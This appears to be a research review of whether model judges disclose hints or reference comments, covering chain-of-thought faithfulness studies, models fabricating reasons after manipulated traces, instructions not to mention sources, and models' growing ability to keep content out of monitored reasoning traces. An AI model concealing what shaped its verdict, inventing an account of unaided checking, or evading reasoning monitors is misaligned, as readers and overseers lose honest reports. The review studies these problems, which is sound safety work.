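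In the best-known study, from Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions from two standard tests, MMLU and the harder GPQA. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. Others contained what looked like leaked grading code, or stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. As Young recounts, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models disclosed doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

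Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer to the suggested wrong option in 10,276 cases. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate depended heavily on which hint they were given.

| What the prompt claimed | Changed answers | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
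| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models disclosed social pressure least often and hints that involved breaking a rule most often. A model that finds a stolen answer key has reason to deliberate about whether to use it, and that deliberation would count as disclosure. An expert's opinion doesn't raise that question. It is also the hint most like an annotator's comment, and models did not disclose it nearly half the time.

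Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. A model's rate also varied with the kind of hint. Qwen 3.5 27B disclosed 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the professor's opinions. Testing a judge with one kind of hint would therefore reveal little about how it treats another.

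These percentages come from reasoning traces, where hints appear far more often than in final answers, so readers of a judge's rationale should expect lower rates. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's for the same model, but this doesn't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the two studies probably applied different standards of disclosure.

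### A right hint gets less credit than a wrong one

Anthropic stopped relying on these tests. In several system cards, the reports that accompany its models, the company wrote that newer Claude models follow planted hints too rarely for the tests to mean much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that quotes these system cards, reran the 2025 experiment on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and disagreed. The newer Claude models followed hints less often than those in the original study, but every model still followed them often enough to measure.

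Open-weight models disclosed hints the most. OpenAI's models disclosed them less over time, from fairly often with GPT-5 to rarely with the GPT-5.6 models, which were also among the most likely to follow wrong hints. The companies behind the newest closed models show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of hints.

Redwood's most useful result for reference comments is that all 30 models disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, so Young's results don't include this comparison.

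Part of this has an innocent explanation. A correct hint can lead a model to a sound argument for the answer, after which the model no longer depends on the hint. Redwood counted such cases as non-disclosure because its standard required the reasoning to use the hint as well as mention it. When Redwood counted any mention as disclosure, the median gap fell to 21 points.

Models also sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without any help. Redwood therefore took the questions each model had missed, ran each one five times in total without the hint, and dropped any that the model ever answered correctly. That left a median gap of 19 points. The individual figures are noisy, because a correct hint can only change a wrong answer, and the strongest models missed as few as 11 questions on one of the tests. But the gap was in the same direction for every model under each of these checks,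 and noise alone would be unlikely to produce that result 30 times.

An earlier experiment showed the same pattern more strongly. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Most reference comments are meant to be helpful and correct. If judges behave like these models, they would disclose good comments less often than bad ones, and experiments that use misleading hints would overstate how often judges disclose reference comments.

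### Where the hint comes from

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) looked at how a hint reaches the model. In their evaluation, FACE-Eval, a user asks for help with an issue people disagree on, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence comes either in the user's message or from a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It is either explicit (a summary that states the preference) or implicit (raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model has to infer it).

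Their standard for disclosure is stricter than a mention. The reasoning trace must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They call the share of preference-following answers that meet this standard the verbalised commitment rate, or VCR. The cue-following rate, CFR, is the share of all answers that follow the preference. Combining them gives the rate at which models follow the preference without saying so:

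UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

The unverbalised adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without disclosing it in the trace. If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, the UAR is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The formula is also useful for judges, because a low disclosure rate does little harm if the hint rarely changes a verdict. In FACE-Eval, the OLMo models seldom disclosed that they were following preferences that came from a tool, but they also seldom followed them.

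All 15 models, which ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, disclosed a preference more often when it came in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The difference in VCR was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also disclosed explicit preferences more often than implicit ones, and not simply because the implicit ones were harder to understand. In a separate test of 11 of the models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. The explicit version still had an advantage of 13–14 points in pairs of texts that the models rated equally clear.

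A comment like the one in the Mill Lane prompt is therefore a favourable case for disclosure, because it is explicit and in the prompt itself. A judge would probably disclose less if it looked up an annotator's notes with a tool or inferred the annotator's taste from past ratings.

Gema and colleagues also tried the reverse of a non-mention instruction, telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to say how each source had shaped the answer. If the models had failed to mention tool results merely out of habit, this instruction should have raised disclosure of those results close to the level for user messages.

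The instruction did not reliably narrow the gap in UAR between preferences from tools and preferences in the user's message. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent adoption increased when the preference was in the user's message. GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models did improve, and GLM 5.2 cut silent adoption of preferences from tools by 4.5 points. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

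More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Raising the effort setting from medium to high reduced silent adoption in GPT-OSS-120B by 5–12 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings.

Lifting a ban on mentioning the reference would presumably increase disclosure less than explicitly asking the judge to cite its sources. So a designer who deletes "do not mention it" from a judge's prompt shouldn't assume that the judge will disclose what influenced its rationales.

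### Asking the model afterwards

A reader who suspects an undisclosed influence could ask the judge about it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models nearly always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

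The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, stating a decision to leave that item out and a reason for it. Plausible reasons included the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, while extreme reasons were declarations of hatred for humans. Without the insertion, the models included the expected item in over 99% of lists. With the insertion, the two Qwen models included it in 7–14% of lists, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% when the reason was extreme and 44% when it was plausible.

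The follow-up question was why the model hadn't mentioned Einstein in its list. An answer counted as disclosure only if it repeated the substance of the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Hao and colleagues divided the other answers into fabricated ones, which give a specific but false reason (for example, that Einstein did his main work before the 20th century), and evasive ones, which give none (for example, saying that there are many great scientists to choose from). They describe fabrication as the usual response, but they report only the disclosure rates, so we can't tell how many answers were of each kind.

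DeepSeek-R1's 35% disclosure rate for plausible reasons is probably too low. According to the method section, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but the results cover all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of its lists with plausible reasons, and asking why it had left the item out would make no sense there. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of those cases. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

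The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may also have encouraged the models to conceal. In the appendix's case studies, it told DeepSeek-R1 that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that "the user must never know" why it had left Einstein out. A disclosure that the paper quotes from the main experiment also mentions a private section that the user can't see. If the main experiment used that prompt, its low rates are not quite a suitable baseline for models that are free to disclose.

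In another case study, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and inserted the same extreme text, a decision to leave out Abraham Lincoln, in different places. When the text was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's instructions and said so when asked. When it was in the system prompt or the reasoning trace, the model made up historical criteria that happened to exclude Lincoln. This is a single example, but it fits the FACE-Eval result that models are more likely to disclose what comes from the user.

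The obvious follow-up question for a judge would be whether the annotator's comment affected its verdict. This might get more admissions than the more open question Hao and colleagues asked, but some might come from judges that the comment hadn't affected. Researchers would still need to check the answers against runs without the comment.

### Labels to ignore and comments to use

Nearly all of these hints, unlike a reference comment, were things the model should have ignored, so a judge that relied on one could disclose it only by giving a bad reason in its rationale. The Mill Lane judge could write "the human comment points out that B invents a date" without admitting to anything improper. Judges might therefore disclose comments much more often than labels.

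The results for correct hints suggest the opposite. A judge that has confirmed the invented date for itself can explain why A is better without saying who noticed the date first. This would be content leakage even though nothing told the judge to hide the source.

The expert's note in Brown and colleagues' experiment falls between a label and a comment. Like a comment, it concerned the work under judgment, but it gave a verdict without reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had originally reached the wrong verdict, the note gave the right one, and Sonnet switched to it 30% of the time. The researchers found that about a third of such corrections across their experiments came from better investigation.

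Telling Sonnet not to defer to any earlier review reduced the harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. A designer who supplies comments wants the helpful changes, and a reader would rely on disclosure to find out which verdicts had changed.

The missing baseline would take little effort to measure. A researcher could give a judge real comments with no ban on mentioning them, pick out the verdicts that changed, and count how many of their rationales credit the comment. It would help to separate comments that identify a checkable defect from those that state a preference, because judges may well present the defects as their own findings but attribute the preferences to the annotator. In that case, a non-mention instruction would remove the most disclosure from rationales based on preferences, which are the hardest to check.

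## What an instruction not to mention the reference does and does not change

Ke and colleagues had GPT-4 write critiques with a reference answer and then rewrite them to hide the reference. They worded their instruction not to mention it differently in two versions of their paper.

The 2023 version used 1,000 requests in Chinese, each answered by ten models. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference, wrote a critique and gave a score from 1 to 10. It then rewrote the critique in a second turn of the same conversation. The prompt for this turn told GPT-4 not to include any information from the reference and added, "do not let the reader discern the existence of a reference answer". But GPT-4 had to keep its account of the answer's merits and faults consistent with the first critique, and it could change the score by at most one point.

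These demands conflict. In an example from Ke and colleagues, a product manager gets advice about a client who wants something the programmers say they can't build. A critique written with a reference faults the advice for not suggesting that the manager break the request into smaller modules, a suggestion that comes from the reference. A rewriter must either keep this complaint, which carries information from the reference, or drop it and change the list of faults. The complaint is true, but the advice leaves out many other things too, and the critique mentions this one because of the reference.

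When Ke and colleagues revised the paper, they lifted the ban on using information from the reference and let GPT-4 draw on specific content from it to help its analysis. They still instructed GPT-4 "do not make the readers feel the presence of the reference answer". GPT-4 was told to change the score only if it found an error serious enough to affect the score.

Asking GPT-4 for critiques without a reference would have avoided the problem, but when they tried this, the scores bunched at the top and bottom of the scale, even when the prompt included detailed criteria. On one benchmark, GPT-4's scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores when it saw a reference and 0.50 when it didn't. Rewriting the critiques kept the scores GPT-4 had given with a reference but removed the signs that it had seen one.

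The revised pipeline also compares pairs of answers, using two methods. One turns a pair of scored critiques into a comparison and then removes the reference. The other removes the reference from each critique before making the comparison. Ke and colleagues kept a comparison only if both methods gave the same result, which removed 7.7% of the pairs. This filter catches inconsistent verdicts, but it can't show that the verdicts no longer depend on the reference. Both methods start from scores that GPT-4 gave with the reference in view, so they could agree on every pair even if the reference determined every verdict.

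The prompt for making these comparisons is even closer to the Mill Lane case. It gives GPT-4 a critique and a score for each answer, tells it to follow the scores when they are far apart, and forbids it to refer to them. The scores are thus meant to decide some verdicts without ever appearing in the explanations.

Ke and colleagues tested what their trained judge loses without the filter or without the explanations, but they didn't test it without the rewriting step. They also had people compare explanations for correctness, readability and consistency with the score. An explanation could do well on all three and still leave out what produced the score.

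### Why the verdict still depends on the reference

Let *X* be the judged texts, *R* the reference, *V* the verdict and *E* the explanation. *N* means that the prompt contains the non-mention instruction. If the instruction works as intended, then

Pr(*E* names *R* | *X*, *R*, *N*) < Pr(*E* names *R* | *X*, *R*, no *N*)

That is, the explanation is less likely to name the reference. But an explanation that never names a reference looks like a judgment based on the texts alone. For that to be accurate, a much stronger condition would have to hold:

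Pr(*V*, *E* | *X*, *R*, *N*) = Pr(*V*, *E* | *X*, *N*)

This condition requires every combination of verdict and explanation to be as likely with the reference as without it. In technical terms, *V* and *E* would be independent of *R* given *X*. The instruction provides no reason to expect this, because the judge still reads *R*. If the judge writes its reasons before its verdict, the probability splits into two factors:

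Pr(*V*, *E* | *X*, *R*, *N*) = Pr(*E* | *X*, *R*, *N*) × Pr(*V* | *X*, *R*, *N*, *E*)

*R* appears in both factors. The reference can supply the points made in the explanation, *E*, and it can also influence the verdict, *V*, directly, because it is still in the prompt when the judge chooses. The judge could therefore write the same explanation it would have written without the reference and still reach a different verdict.

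The instruction makes explanations that name *R* less likely, so others must become more likely, but it doesn't determine which ones. A judge that can't write "the human comment says B invents a date" might look for the date in the document and report what it finds. Or it might write that A is more concise. The instruction could even change the verdict, for instance if the judge drops the point about the date and goes back to preferring B for covering the petition.

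*V* and *E* could still be independent of *R*, since the judge might ignore the comment or might always have found the invented date by itself. But a designer includes a useful comment to improve the verdict, which means they want the verdict to depend on it. If the explanation doesn't mention the comment, a reader can't infer from the omission that the comment had no effect.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose that comments decide half of a judge's verdicts. Without the instruction, the judge discloses this influence in 60% of those cases and never reports it when it wasn't there. Out of 100 rationales, 30 disclose the influence and 70 don't. The comment decided 20 of those 70 verdicts, so a reader who sees no disclosure can lower their estimate that the comment was decisive from 50% to 29%. Now suppose that the judge follows the instruction perfectly and its verdicts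 stay the same. None of the 100 rationales discloses the influence, and the comment still decided 50 of the verdicts, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the comments is worse off, since they have no reason to suspect any influence.

### Four ways to explain the Mill Lane verdict

In the Mill Lane example, the judge picks B without the human comment and A with it. The table gives four explanations it might write for choosing A. The first comes from a prompt without the instruction not to mention the comment, and the other three come from the full prompt.

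| Output | What the judge writes | As an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | "A is better. The human comment pointed out that B invents a date, and the document confirms this by giving only 'Tuesday'. That outweighs B's mention of the petition." | Faithful |
| Explicit leakage | "A is better because, as the comment notes, B invents a date." | Faithful but thin |
| Silent use after checking | "A is better. B dates the vote to 14 March, but the document gives only 'Tuesday'." | Incomplete |
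| Silent use with an invented account | "A is better. I went through both summaries unaided, checking every detail, and found that B's date has no support in the document." | False |

These labels assume that we know how the judge reached its verdict. We can't tell that from the explanation alone, because a judge could write the open explanation after choosing A for some unrelated reason.

Explicit leakage, where the judge mentions the reference, breaks the instruction, but it shows the reader which fault decided the verdict and where the judge got it. The explanation is still thin because it doesn't say whether the judge checked the date.

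When the judge checks the reference comment and then explains its verdict without mentioning the comment, everything in the explanation is true, and the date did decide the verdict. The explanation leaves out that a human caught the error, which matters only to readers who want to know what the judge can do by itself. In a hint experiment like Young's, this explanation would count as a failure to disclose.

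The invented account is just as accurate about the date, but it falsely describes the judge as finding the error unaided, when the comment had pointed it out. A reader can't detect this by checking the document, and would need to see the prompt or rerun the judge without the comment and find that it no longer catches the error.

### When the instruction could help

There is a decent case for telling a judge not to mention the comment. A judge that may cite it can write "the annotator says B invents a date" and stop there. A judge that can't cite it has to find support for the complaint in the texts, and may discover that the comment is wrong. Its explanation is also easier to use, because a reader who has never seen the annotator's notes can compare "14 March" with "Tuesday" in the texts without trusting the annotator or the judge.

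For this to work, the comment has to make a claim that the judge can check against the texts, which rules out opinions such as "B sounds stiff". The judge also has to check the claim and drop any complaint that fails. Brown and colleagues' judges sometimes made up evidence to support the verdict in an expert's note, and a judge that has to justify a complaint from the texts might do the same. Finally, the verdict has to depend on the points that pass the check. A judge could leave a false complaint out of its reasons but still pick A because the annotator evidently preferred it, in which case its reasons would be accurate but have little to do with its choice.

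A researcher could test this with false comments. In the Mill Lane prompt, "B invents a date" could be replaced with the false comment "B gets the cost of the repairs wrong". The judge would see each comment with and without the instruction not to mention the reference. If the instruction encourages checking, adding it should make the false comment appear in fewer explanations and change fewer verdicts, while the true comment keeps its effect. If the false comment appears just as often but without attribution, the instruction is only hiding where it came from.

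Even if the instruction encourages checking, a designer can ask for checking directly. A prompt could require a quotation from the texts for every point, as Tapwal and colleagues' procedure does, and still let the judge acknowledge the comment. The judge could also write its reasons in one field and list its sources in another, which would give readers self-contained reasons if they need them and keep the record of the comment.

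The program that runs the judge could add a line to each rationale stating that the prompt included a human comment. Because the program builds the prompt, this doesn't rely on the judge to report the comment. The line wouldn't show whether the comment affected the verdict, but it would stop readers from assuming that the judge had worked without one.

These alternatives suit rationales that people read. Ke and colleagues were producing training text, so they had a stronger reason to remove every mention of a reference, regardless of what habits the trained judge might pick up as a result.

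### Withholding and denying

A judge told "Do not mention it in your reasons" has to withhold the comment, but it doesn't have to deny that there was one or make up a story about how it found the error. Ke and colleagues' wording goes further, because it concerns what the reader believes. A false account of independent checking would hide the reference better than silence, so a judge could produce one while following that instruction closely. A designer who only wants self-contained reasons should therefore prefer the narrower wording.

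OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has rules for both withholding and denying. The rules below are from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. Developers and users can override this default, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes truthfulness as this kind of default.

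The Mill Lane instruction is explicit, so it permits the silent explanation after checking. It forbids explicit leakage, and it doesn't permit the invented account either, because an instruction to omit something doesn't authorize lying about it. Under the 2025 rules, a model may never lie to protect an instruction that is only implicitly confidential.

The rules change if the prompt explicitly marks something as confidential. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (a false statement), and revealing the confidential information. In one example, the prompt forbids the word "delve" and calls this instruction strictly confidential. If a user asks whether the instructions include the word, the model should refuse to answer. If the user then demands a yes or no on whether it has recently seen the phrase "Never use the word",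 the approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI labels a lie of commission. Without the confidentiality label, a model asked whether it may use the word should admit that it can't.

If the Mill Lane prompt marked the comment as strictly confidential, this ranking would place explicit leakage below the invented account, although the leak is the better explanation. The invented account would still break the rules, because OpenAI allows lies only as a last resort. Nobody has asked the judge how it found the error, so it can give only the true reason about the date.

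An explicit order to mislead is enough to make a misleading answer compliant, even without a confidentiality label. In another example, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect, if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4, and the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that developers who use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. By the same logic, a prompt that told the judge to claim it had worked unaided could make the invented account compliant, but the designer would be the one choosing to deceive the reader.

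A judge could also choose an option between full disclosure and silence by writing, "These reasons don't cover everything I was given." This would warn the reader not to infer anything from its silence about a comment. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't want models to apply instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are explicitly confidential. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. But the same part of the document advises models not to hint at hidden messages that the reader may not know about, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would approve of the judge's warning.

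The judge's silence about the reference comment doesn't mislead the person who wrote the prompt, because they already know about it. It could mislead someone else who reads the rationale, such as a customer comparing products. The judge usually can't tell who will read it. OpenAI notes that a model used through its API has no way of knowing whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The designer is much better placed to make sure readers learn about the comment.

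OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target, so its rules don't establish how a given judge will behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, doesn't establish this for Claude judges either. It covers Anthropic's mainline models, some specialised models don't fully fit it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Researchers therefore have to measure whether models obey an instruction not to mention the reference, and whether they lie to do so.

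## Whether models obey when told to keep something out of their reasoning

A judge that writes a reasoning trace can mention a reference comment in the trace, the rationale, or both. In the Mill Lane case, the trace might read, "The comment says B invents a date. The document only says Tuesday, so that's right. I shouldn't mention the comment." The rationale might read, "B gives a date that does not appear in the document." The judge has followed the instruction in its rationale, but anyone who can open the trace can see that the point came from the comment.

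The instruction "do not mention it in your reasons" doesn't make clear whether "reasons" includes the reasoning trace. Nobody appears to have given a judge such an instruction and then checked both its trace and its answer. But researchers have measured how often other models mention hints in their traces and answers, and how well they follow instructions about what to write in each.

### What reaches the answer without any order

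Much of what models write in their traces never reaches the final answer, even when no instruction tells them to leave it out. Young searched the traces and answers of the 12 reasoning models separately for words tied to each hint, such as "professor" or "grader". On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
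|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Young interprets the gap as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it in their answers. The answer format could explain at least part of it. The prompt told the models to select exactly one of four options, and an answer that consists of a letter and a line of explanation has little room to mention the professor. The keyword search also inflates the rate for the traces, because it counts those that mention the professor only to dismiss the opinion. Young's main disclosure rates, which use a stricter standard, are lower.

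A judge has to give reasons, so it has more opportunity to mention an influence than a model answering a multiple-choice question. Judges in the label experiments also had this opportunity, but they rarely mentioned the labels. If GPT-OSS-120B treated a reference comment the way it treated these hints, an instruction covering only the rationale would remove almost no mentions of the comment, and what happens to the trace would matter much more.

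### Orders about the trace

In March 2026, OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of tests of whether models can follow instructions about their own chains of thought (CoT). OpenAI described the results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, and the researchers, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), summarized them in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*.

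Each of the 14,076 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the reasoning trace. Some tell the model to leave something out, such as the word "chromosome" when reasoning about genetics. Others tell it to add something, such as a given word at the end of every sentence, or to change the style, such as writing only in lower case. The score is the share of traces that comply.

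All 13 models did badly, scoring from 0.1% to 15.4%. They were much better at following instructions about their final outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, complied in 61.9% of outputs but only 2.7% of traces. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that models often fail to follow instructions while reasoning, using a separate benchmark, *ReasonIF*.

OpenAI reports that the models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it, so they had not simply misunderstood. This habit is especially a problem when the instruction is not to mention something, because a judge that writes "I must not mention the human comment" has already mentioned it. To obey fully, the judge has to follow the instruction without writing it down.

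Larger models complied somewhat more often. Compliance fell when the models reasoned for longer, when the problems were harder, and when a correct answer depended on the written reasoning. Part of the effect of length probably comes from the scoring, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model has a 99% chance of avoiding a banned word in each sentence, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of avoiding the word for 10 sentences but only a 37% chance for 100.

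Reinforcement learning also lowered compliance. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model as it trained on maths problems, and its compliance score fell more than tenfold. They saw compliance fall with training in four model families. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning traces raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points.

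OpenAI took this as good news for safety, because a model that can't keep "chromosome" out of its trace probably can't keep a plan to misbehave out of it either. Someone auditing a judge would similarly hope that the trace will reveal the reference comment even if the prompt says not to mention it.

### Leaving out is a different skill from adding

A single compliance score combines abilities that may be largely unrelated. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared 12 models on eight instructions drawn from CoT-Control and *ReasonIF*. Six concerned additions or style, such as numbering each sentence or writing in Spanish. The other two told the model to leave out either a specified word or all first-person expressions.

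Models that did well on one of the six addition and style tasks tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two omission tasks were also correlated (0.74). Correlations between the two groups of tasks ranged from −0.66 to 0.05 and averaged −0.29. With only 12 models and two omission tasks, this is weak evidence that the abilities trade off against each other, but it is a good reason not to predict how well a judge will obey a non-mention instruction from how well it writes in capitals.

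The groups also seem to fail for different reasons. Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B began nearly every trace with "Okay". In four of the addition and style tasks, about 98% of the failed traces broke the instruction with their first word. A model told to write in capitals fails if it opens with "Okay", but that failure is better evidence of a habit than of an inability to hide things. Some of the low scores in March may therefore have been less reassuring than they looked.

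The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Van Deventer and colleagues found that models better at following instructions about additions and style were mostly more monitorable, but models better at following omission instructions were sometimes less so. They recommend reporting omission separately, and that figure would be more useful than the average to anyone choosing a judge.

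The omission score measures only part of what a non-mention instruction asks for. A judge could write "the annotator's note" instead of "comment", which would pass a check for that word but still reveal the source. It could also drop every reference to the source but keep the comment's point about the date, which would be content leakage.

### An order to conceal a cue

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested something much closer to a non-mention instruction. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In a condition called Direct Concealment, the prompt also told the model not to state what drove its answer. Another language model then judged whether each trace acknowledged the guess and relied on it.

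The models came from ByteDance's Ouro family. They are looped, meaning they pass their internal representation of the text through the same layers several times before producing each word. This adds computation without adding parameters. The default is four passes, and the researchers also tried six and eight.

Their score allows for the fact that a model may not have needed the guess. Let *X* be 1 if the prompt includes the guess and 0 if it doesn't, let *Y* be 1 if the answer is correct, and let *Z* be 1 if the reader finds that the trace relies on the guess. For each question, they compute

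TE = E[*Y* | *X* = 1] − E[*Y* | *X* = 0]

*R* = TE / E[*Y* | *X* = 1]

Score = min(E[*Z* | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1] / *R*, 1)

TE, the total effect, is how much the guess raises the chance of a correct answer. *R* is the smallest share of the correct answers that must be due to the guess. Suppose a model is right in one of four runs without the guess and in all four with it. Then TE and *R* are both 0.75, so at least three of the four correct answers came from the guess. If the reader finds reliance on the guess in two of the four traces, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. Finding it in three or more traces would give 100%.

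The table gives the scores for the smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, when the prompt ordered it to conceal the guess.

| Task | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

At the default setting, the instruction often failed. On the logic problems, the traces revealed more than three-quarters of the reliance they would need to reveal for a full score. With eight passes, the same model revealed much less on these problems, and changes in accuracy or trace length didn't fully explain the drop. On the other five tasks, the traces revealed about as much with eight passes as at the default setting. Looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

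The models are very small, and the logic set had only 50 questions before the researchers dropped any where the guess didn't help at every depth. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size. The cue was always correct, so it was more like a good reference comment than the misleading hints in most other experiments were.

In some traces at greater depth, the model worked out an answer and then treated the guess as an independent check on it, or didn't mention the guess. A judge could similarly write, "14 March isn't in the document, and the comment agrees," which mentions the comment without crediting it. That would be accurate if the judge had found the date by itself, but misleading if it had looked for the date only because of the comment.

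### Newer models comply more often

Scores were low in March but have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes results on how well models control their reasoning traces. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, quotes the compliance rates for traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

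Comparing traces of equal length removes the advantage a model gets from writing less. The commentary points out that this understates the practical difference, because Astra also needs fewer words. It describes the gains among recent Claude models as less dramatic, but earlier Claude models started well ahead of OpenAI's.

It is unclear why compliance rose so fast. According to the commentary, Astra's control over its traces increased during training, whereas the OLMo model's decreased. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control. The March finding about reinforcement learning held across four model families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it evidently doesn't hold for every kind of training. The effect may depend on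 whether the training rewards following instructions as well as getting the right answer.

AISI's own tests show the same trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning traces. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up in traces tens of thousands of words long.

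AISI limits this finding to tests in which the model was explicitly told to leave something out, and has no figures on how common such omissions are in ordinary use. That limit is important for anyone worried about models hiding things of their own accord, but matters much less for a judge told not to mention the reference, since that judge has been given such an instruction. A judge comparing two short summaries also doesn't need to write tens of thousands of words, so its reasoning traces would fall in the range of lengths where models comply best.

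A model judge may also be able to use a comment without writing out any reasoning. AISI had models answer maths problems without showing their working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Using a comment can be much easier than that, since comparing "14 March" with "Tuesday" takes a person only a few seconds.

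However, OpenAI found that Astra didn't seem able to disguise its reasoning as something else when a task required reasoning in writing. This would help prevent a judge from hiding a comment's influence only if the comment needed working out, such as a claim that step 14 of a long proof fails. Most comments in preference data are much simpler, and "B sounds stiff" needs no working out.

Instructions also seem better at making a model harder to monitor than at making it easier to monitor. When a monitor tried to catch Astra cheating on tasks, Astra was harder to catch if the prompt asked it to be less monitorable than if the prompt asked it to be more monitorable. But asking it to be more monitorable did not make it easier to catch than usual. This resembles the FACE-Eval result, in which asking models to credit their sources didn't reliably reduce silent use of them. A designer who has trained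 or prompted a judge to keep comments out of its reasoning trace may not be able to get them back by asking.

### What an auditor can still see

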